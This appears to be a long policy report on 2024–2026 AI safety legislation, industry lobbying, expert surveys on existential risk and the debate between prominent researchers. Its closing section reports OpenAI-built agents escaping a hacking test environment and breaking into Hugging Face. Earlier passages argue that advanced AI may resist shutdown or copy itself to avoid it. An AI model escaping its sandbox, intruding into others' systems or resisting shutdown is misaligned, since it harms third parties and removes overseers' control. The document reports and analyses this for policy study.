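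Illinois legislators had been considering requirements for published protocols and annual outside audits since at least early 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The governor signed the state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began their intrusion into Hugging Face and ten days before the company disclosed it, so the incident cannot explain the law. Expert warnings were not the only influence on the law, because Anthropic had announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April, and such announcements by developers had begun to have some of the effect of an incident.

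California returned to the question of outside checks with SB 813 in September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 draft proposed private standards bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, according to Content Engine LLC's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*. The state would authorise these bodies, developers could volunteer for certification, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits. *Open Letter*, signed by Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and others, called that draft the best-designed model so far. These four had also written the letter supporting SB 1047, which exposed careless developers to lawsuits, whereas the SB 813 draft offered careful developers some protection. The draft's critics thought private certification could weaken accountability. By September 2026 lawmakers also knew about Hugging Face, so SB 813 is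 a poor test of what warnings can do alone.

### The industry's arguments

Industry groups used much the same arguments against all of these bills, and the arguments differ greatly in quality.

Opponents argued most often that regulation would slow innovation. A coalition of organisations and individuals warned in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that the bill would stifle innovation and harm the state's economy. The best evidence for this argument concerned open models. International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) says that researchers use these models to study how AI works, and that a developer might stop releasing them if it were liable for later misuse. Bommasani and colleagues, however, noted that seat belt laws had not made American carmakers less competitive, though an AI safeguard may limit what the model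 does, while a seat belt does not affect a car's engine. California's developers have kept releasing models since SB 53 took effect, but that law places too light a burden on them to show what SB 1047 would have done.

Opponents also said that American rules would help China. Chinese developers are serious competitors, and a safety duty that significantly delayed American models could reduce the American lead. However, California's laws apply to companies that do business there, wherever they are based, and supporters of SB 1047 argued that it was less restrictive than China's own AI regulations. Bommasani and colleagues added that a major safety failure would damage the reputation of American products abroad.

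The claim that SB 1047 and SB 53 would harm small firms was weak on its face, because SB 1047 started at $100 million in training costs and SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still told legislators in 2025 that SB 53 would burden startups. A more plausible concern was that many startups build on open models from large companies and would lose them if liability made those companies more cautious.

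Chamber of Progress also complained that companies would have to plan for "hypothetical risks". The risks were partly hypothetical in 2024, and the working group conceded in 2025 that some experts thought they were decades away. But the developers' own test results had become the main evidence that the risks were growing. AI companies published alarming findings while their trade associations called the danger hypothetical. Fossil-fuel companies, by contrast, had publicly disputed climate science that their own researchers confirmed.

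Another objection was that large companies would use regulation to shut out rivals, a form of regulatory capture. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation, and a big company can more easily afford compliance staff. But Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, which would be odd if it protected them, and the revenue test in SB 53 favours their smaller competitors. The claim of capture is more convincing in a different sense, since the companies succeeded in weakening the rules.

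The industry's strongest argument was for a single federal rule. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, California and New York have different reporting deadlines, and the working group itself wanted states to harmonise their rules. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. It also overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk, much as the industry wanted Congress to override state laws. The argument's weakness was that Congress had no comparable rule to replace the state laws.

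### The campaign for federal preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have preempted most state AI laws by banning their enforcement for ten years. Fisher Phillips' *California unveils landmark AI policy blueprint* noted that Congress was still debating the ban when the California working group reported in June. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the ban, and its supporters had offered no federal safety standard in return. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which the ban would probably have made unenforceable.

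Supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill at the end of 2025 and failed again. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so these laws remained in force while the administration pressed Congress for a national framework. Congress had not passed one by July 2026.

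### Lobbying and the super PACs

The industry's spending grew along with the threat of regulation. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Much larger sums followed through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the main network against state regulation, started in August 2025. It aimed to elect candidates in both parties who opposed a patchwork of state rules and favoured a national framework, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps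 News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

By the November 2026 midterms, Public First, which supports AI regulation, had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and its main opponent, Leading the Future, had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. On these figures, the advocates of regulation outspent their main opponents. Each side got much of its advertising money from an AI company, directly or through the company's president, so the contest was not simply industry money against expert opinion. The figures leave out other donations by the same people. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's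 super PAC spent $166 million.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, spending $50.7 million on them. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future's most prominent target was Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost the primary in June. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News).

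### Whether the money changed outcomes

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, and Public First's candidates, who included Wiener, won 10 of 17. These totals are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates already expected to win and lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a report by WIRED.

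Political scientists have good reason to doubt that late campaign money achieves much. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and found an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate in general elections. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters cannot simply follow their party. This supports the networks' decision to spend early and makes it plausible that the advertising against Bores hurt him. But his supporters spent nearly twice as much, so money alone cannot explain his defeat. No published study isolates the effect of either network's spending.

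Industry spending can also backfire. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Polls before the midterms showed wide distrust of AI, which may have made open industry support a liability for some candidates.

Money may matter more between elections. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group ask for meetings with members of Congress, and offices were three to four times as likely to provide a senior official when they knew the attendees were donors. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed about 100 issues in Washington and found that the better-funded side won only slightly more often, while the side defending existing policy had a large advantage. That advantage helps the AI industry oppose a federal safety law, since none exists, but hurts its campaign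 for federal preemption, because state laws are now part of existing policy.

A super PAC can also influence legislators who never face its advertisements. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which favours regulation, told WIRED that Leading the Future had wanted to intimidate lawmakers into staying away from AI safety altogether. Such an effect would be very hard to measure, since it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. Illinois, at least, was not deterred, and its law came two weeks after Bores's defeat.

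## Disagreement among AI experts

Famous scientists argued for and against California's SB 1047 in 2024. When experts disagree, a government would want to know how many hold each view. Open letters are a poor way to find out. Surveys are better, though people on both sides quote them selectively.

### What a list of signatures proves

Only people who agree with an open letter sign it, so readers cannot tell how many people the organisers approached, how many refused, or how many never heard of it. The 2023 extinction statement had more than 350 signatories at launch, and these might have been most of the experts who saw it or a small fraction.

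A long list of signatories can be weak evidence of expert opinion. The Oregon Petition, launched in 1998 by opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, eventually claimed more than 31,000 American signatories with science degrees who denied that greenhouse gases were causing catastrophic warming. That is about as many as signed the AI pause letter. But the petition was open to millions of Americans with a science degree, and few signatories were climate scientists.

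Surveys and interviews about AI risk can also be skewed by who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between, but people who think AI may kill everyone are also more likely to attend such an event. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had the same problem with its 2026 interviews of current and former staff of the leading laboratories. The interviewers admitted that they had approached people through their own contacts and that those with something to say were more willing to take part, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý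 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Signatories think for themselves, but many have read the same books and work in the same few places, so their signatures are not entirely separate judgements. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case of this problem, in which researchers put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The researchers warn that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

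A list of names proves only that serious people from different fields, countries and employers hold a view. That is enough to answer a minister who thinks only cranks worry about AI.

### Surveys that count the people who did not answer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of the survey. In the table, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

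| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or similar | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), comes from a looser question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. It still shows that the typical researcher saw a real chance of disaster six years before ChatGPT.

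*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which each participant received one of three questions about extinction. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covered only the next 100 years, and the third asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. Since loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause these outcomes, its probability cannot exceed that of all the ways combined. Respondents evidently found the danger easier to believe in when the question described how it would happen.

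AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the similar answers to its differently worded questions as a sign that the result is robust. That is fair for the number's rough size, but the difference between 5% and 10% is not meaningful.

The 2024 round needs the same caution. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the broad question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds.

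Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions of the question, about 760 (51%) gave a probability of at least 10%. A list of signatures would have contained only people from that group. The survey also shows that the 760 are under 4% of the researchers invited. Nobody knows what the 90% of invitees who did not answer think, and they may care less about the subject than those who did. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but such checks can compare only known traits such as career stage, not opinions.

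The 2024 survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less than they used to. Its answers were more than 18 months old at publication, so they predate both Anthropic's Mythos model and the Hugging Face incident.

### One distribution, several headlines

If ten researchers put the probability of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%, almost exactly the figures from the 2023 survey.

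A campaigner can report that at least half of the ten experts put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, since six do. An industry lobbyist can report that most of them think extinction is unlikely, since nine put the risk below 50%. A journalist can write that the average expert sees a one-in-six chance, though only three gave a figure that high. All three claims are true, but a reader who saw only one would be misled about the group's views.

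"Unlikely" is the most misleading of these descriptions for a government. Britain's safety regulator treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial plant may impose on a member of the public. Even if researchers meant 5% over a century, the annual risk would be about five times that limit, and it would apply to everyone at once.

These estimates may not be reliable enough for such careful arithmetic, though. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely extinction from AI was, using two question formats. When people answered in percentages, the typical answer was a few per cent. When the question gave odds for other rare events as a guide, the typical answer was about 1 in 15 million. Researchers probably handle small probabilities better than the public, but some of them may say "5%" when they mean only that they can't rule it out.

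### Whether more discussion brings experts together

In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They debated for months and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By the end, the AI specialists' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

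Superforecasters have strong records, which would normally be a reason to trust the lower figure, but they predicted AI progress poorly. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute then ran a smaller experiment, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. After eight weeks, the two groups' medians were about 20% and 0.1%, hardly closer than at the beginning. The groups expected much the same things to happen before 2030 and disagreed mainly about what would follow, so a few more years of evidence seems unlikely to settle the matter. Participants thought one of the results most likely to narrow the gap was proof that a model could copy itself, acquire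 resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected even that to close only a small part of it.

The institute now surveys a standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, and the public expects slower progress than the experts do in 71% of the forecasts. In late spring 2026 the panel's organisers also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr reports Bloomberg's view that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds remain disturbingly high.

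Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Roughly two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

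| Statement | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
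| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

The first and third percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must think both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. If they had been asked to sign a letter instead, these people could only have signed or not signed.

The respondents fell into two groups. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. The first group tended to know less about ideas from safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This term refers to the claim that systems with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

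Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his evidence is thin. Knowing the term correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the view that risks are overstated, and the causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. He also had each participant read one of four passages, three warning about technological risk and one an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's views. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, a good explanation should have had some effect, though a short passage is a weak test and only 87 people finished that part.

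### Four things they disagree about

The argument about AI risk combines several disputes, and experts who agree on one of them may disagree on the next.

Few surveyed researchers deny that the risk exists. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Most researchers are uncertain, but people with extreme views get most of the attention.

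Disagreement about timing is much wider. The researchers who gave 2042 for machines that could do every task gave 2098 for the full automation of all occupations. The organisers are not sure why the dates are 56 years apart. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of only 103 researchers, in which 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. A government that expects decades of warning will sensibly put off costly rules, so this dispute may affect policy more than the one about whether the danger is real.

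Experts also mean different things by a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists took part in a Delphi study, a multi-round survey that lets participants revise their answers. Their choices of the three greatest concerns for 2025–2030 "showed dispersion rather than consensus". Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the panel estimated a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds safeguards. The panel counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also financial losses of over $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack could cause without killing anybody. Readers could easily confuse this estimate with the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, which is about extinction or permanent loss of power.

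Individual estimates are just as hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within a decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes its 50% figure for Geoffrey Hinton from a Wikipedia list. Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but he may not have changed his mind, since the two figures cover different periods.

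Surveys show that most AI researchers want more work on safety, but they are almost evenly split on how fast AI should progress. In 2016, 47% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) later found that 68% did. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research. But when the same respondents chose the pace of global progress that would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower, and 29% the same. A statement calling for more research funding could therefore accurately claim expert consensus, but the demand in the pause letter could not.

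### LeCun's case

Field reports that Yann LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero. Part of his argument is that language models, which learn by predicting text, have no proper model of the physical world and cannot really plan, so making them bigger will not bring them to human level. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company pursuing a different design, which gives him a stake in the argument, as Altman and Amodei have in theirs.

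The stronger part of the argument is about motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Social animals evolved that urge, they argued, but engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. LeCun expects AI to become safe as jet engines did, through long testing and improvement, and he thinks it is too early to regulate a machine that nobody knows how to build.

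Hinton and Yoshua Bengio reply that the machine needs no such urge. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off, so it may resist shutdown for that reason alone. LeCun answers that engineers can build in objectives and limits that prevent this. But that assumes they can state the objectives correctly and check that the system follows them, and the UN scientific panel found no scientific guarantee that they can check this.

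LeCun's argument that language models will stop short of human level has weakened, because they have improved quickly at long software tasks that need some planning. He may still be right, but a system below human level can do serious damage, and the worry about AI systems' goals would apply equally to whatever design replaces language models, including his own.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades. They argue that new methods and products can be developed quickly, but that hospitals, firms and governments change their habits slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to notice and correct failures.

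They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very clever model can do little harm if its operators limit what it can reach, monitor it and keep the means to stop it. They therefore recommend resilience, meaning stronger defences against many kinds of failure, over restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those organisations not making mistakes.

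The best reply is that some uses of AI do not have to spread through society. A developer can give a new model to its own engineers on the day it finishes training, and an attacker does not have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to approve a model. Mythos could find flaws in widely used software before any customer had bought the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Mozilla then fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which is the sort of defence they recommend. But that defence depended on Anthropic choosing to warn the software makers.

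The two sides have since agreed on some points. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. Although they disagree enormously about the probability of disaster, they agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also favoured transparency and outside audits, and wanted governments to watch for any secret, self-accelerating burst of AI progress inside a company. Their recommendations resemble the measures that companies persuaded California's legislators to drop.

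### The case Hinton and Bengio make

Hinton's argument rests mainly on what people don't know. They have never built anything smarter than themselves, and he knows of hardly any case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bengio worries most about speed and about agency, meaning systems that act rather than just answer questions. He has said that AI may not leave decades to respond, as climate change did.

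Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are too vague to test. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts the usual example of an engineered virus. He argues that biological parts have to come together in the right order and under the right conditions, and that most attempts fail, since otherwise drug design would be easy. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a cleverer system could trick one of them into making the virus.

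Xing's point is a strong argument against a quick extinction by plague, but a weaker one against a pathogen that kills millions or a gradual loss of control. Khlaaf is right that nobody can test "AI will kill everyone" in advance, but researchers can test parts of the claim, such as whether models resist shutdown or help a novice in a laboratory. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof, since Khlaaf wants evidence before anyone accepts the prediction and Hinton wants evidence of safety before anyone builds the machine.

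### Whether it helps to tell people that experts agree

Consensus messaging means telling people what share of experts agree, in order to change their beliefs or their support for policy. Most of the research is about climate change. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Their estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points more than those of a control group. In the researchers' gateway belief model, people who learn that scientists agree become surer that climate change is real and more worried about it, and then support action.

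Dan Kahan (2017) objected that participants who read the message supported action about as much as the control group did. The later steps in the model were based on correlations between participants' answers. Two larger studies allow a better test. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested climate messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The effects below are in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

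| Effect on | 2022 meta-analysis | 2024 study in 27 countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates of how many scientists agree | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the facts themselves | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | Not covered | 0.05, possibly zero |
| Support for public action | Not covered | No direct effect |

People therefore accept the message about scientists, change their own beliefs slightly, and support much the same policies as before. Većkalov and colleagues also tried adding that most climate scientists call the situation a crisis, but this made no further difference. The messages worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists, which makes them useful for correcting a false impression. But participants read only one message once, and years of repetition might have a larger effect.

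Three studies on AI come close to this design, but none told participants what share of experts agree. Field had people read arguments, Hoes and Gilardi showed them headlines, and the Harvard researchers polled an audience before and after an event. Such a message would also be hard to write for AI. Climate messages can say that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but the strongest accurate message about AI would be that about half of surveyed researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar outcome.

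Such a message could even backfire on people who want regulation, because an American who learned what AI experts think might well become less worried. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of American AI experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

### What visible disagreement does to trust

Experiments suggest that disagreement among experts can do harm, even though agreement changes policy support so little. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found in a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. Derek Koehler (2016) found that people who read one comment from each side thought experts were more evenly divided than they were, even when they also saw the true numbers. A television debate between LeCun and Hinton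 might therefore mislead viewers about how divided experts are, even if the presenter introduces it fairly.

Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that reports of experts contradicting one another tended to damage trust or belief, while technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, had a neutral or positive effect. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly.

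Disagreement among experts helps to explain why campaigners prefer a short statement. The 2023 extinction statement is a single sentence, and its signatories may have included people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50%. Leaving out these differences avoids a public quarrel, but an official who asks the signatories a follow-up question will soon discover them.

When experts disagree, an assessment has room to give a range, describe the competing views, and identify the evidence that would decide between them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio et al., 2024) states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition has a more defensive disclaimer, that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any particular contributor. This protects contributors,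 but a minister cannot learn from it who dissents or why. The IPCC's rules on competing views come closer to what a government needs. Research on trust suggests that AI assessors should present disagreement as a range with reasons attached, not as a contest between two famous names.

### The proposal for NeurIPS

Rishi Bommasani, one of the lead writers of the California report, thinks AI needs a body that builds consensus. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, he distinguishes producing evidence, reviewing it, and forming agreement about it. He regards the Safety Report as the best review available, but says nobody is working to form agreement. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to do this. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he thinks no other venue can claim to represent the field as well.

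Bommasani suggests trials that would need few resources. The conference could set up a standing working group that reports every December, invite papers that try to resolve a disputed point, or hold debates and survey the audience before and after. He suggests two technical questions as subjects, both of which existing rules depend on. The EU AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models by "state of the art" methods without specifying what those are. Lawmakers also need a threshold for deciding which models to cover, and researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good one.

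He expects colleagues to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and answers that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and that its scope has always grown. To those who think AI researchers are too divided, he replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and that opponents can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. The joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group supports this last point.

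Other difficulties are more serious. Companies pay for much of the conference and employ many of the people who attend. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewing papers could be adapted, but a reviewer's friendship with an author is a much smaller problem than an industry's interest in its own regulation. Governments would also have no part in the process, so they could disown the result more easily than an IPCC summary. He wrote the paper before the UN panel existed, so the gap he describes is narrower now. Consensus texts also tend to be weakest on extreme outcomes, where AI experts disagree most.

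The proposal is therefore better suited to testing methods and thresholds than to questions about the probability of extinction. The survey would probably be the most useful trial. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked language-technology researchers for their own opinions and for guesses about their colleagues' opinions. The researchers greatly overestimated how many people in the field believed that bigger models would solve its practical problems. NeurIPS could ask its attendees both kinds of question about AI risk every year, publish how many declined to answer, and report company employees' answers separately.

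## Warnings and incidents together in 2026

The experts who warned governments about AI in 2023 and 2025 had no serious incident to point to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Over the next four months, open letters, a resignation and news of further break-ins came so close together that politicians often cited several at once, so it is hard to tell which of them led a government to act. The exception is the period before July, when the United States changed its policy without any visible AI incident.

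### The executive order of 2 June

For more than a year after Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order, his administration largely left AI companies alone. In April 2026, Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a review before release. Two days later, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

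Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called it off when some technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony, according to Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026). He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly phoned him to object (AFP, *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, in The Straits Times). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while companies had pushed for 14.

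*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order that Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to design classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Developers may then voluntarily let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Trump also ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval, which Hassett had implied with his comparison to medicines. Other sections set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and tell the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers.

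Trump's stated reason was that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations". He named no incident, company or study, but AFP wrote that concern about Mythos triggered the order, and Gold wrote that the administration had taken a more hands-off approach until Anthropic unveiled the model. But one of Axios's sources said the review was in the works before Mythos came out, so the Mythos announcement probably sped up a plan that some officials already had.

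Anthropic's warning about Mythos was a company's claim about its own product, not an expert statement, and the model had harmed nobody, so there was no visible incident. Officials had good reason to take the claim more seriously than a letter from scientists warning of extinction, who have no model for officials to test or use. Anthropic gave selected companies and governments access to Mythos, so they could see what it did. Some officials also wanted to use it, and Axios reported that the White House was looking for a way round the government's ban on Anthropic's products so that agencies could.

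The order is hard to judge because its central part, a voluntary framework, is not public. By September the White House had outlined the framework to a handful of companies. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates from left and right had asked the White House to publish the details, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for them. The toughest federal action of the summer, a separate order that made Anthropic disable two models, relied on export controls instead. Fortune (2026) describes two months in which the administration restricted and selectively released models with few rules.

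### The Hugging Face incident and the first bills

On 11 July, agents built on OpenAI models escaped an environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and began breaking into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said no human attacker could have managed so many attacks, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

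The incident was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could follow, so it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than anything else in AI so far. Within two days, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, described the bill that day as a response to the hack.

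Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems and would make them report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

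The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and involve systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face intrusion began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Exempting tests is sensible as long as they stay inside the laboratory, and Lieu and Moran may have drafted the bill too fast to account for tests that do not. California's lawmakers had more time, but they left a similar gap in SB 53 a year earlier.

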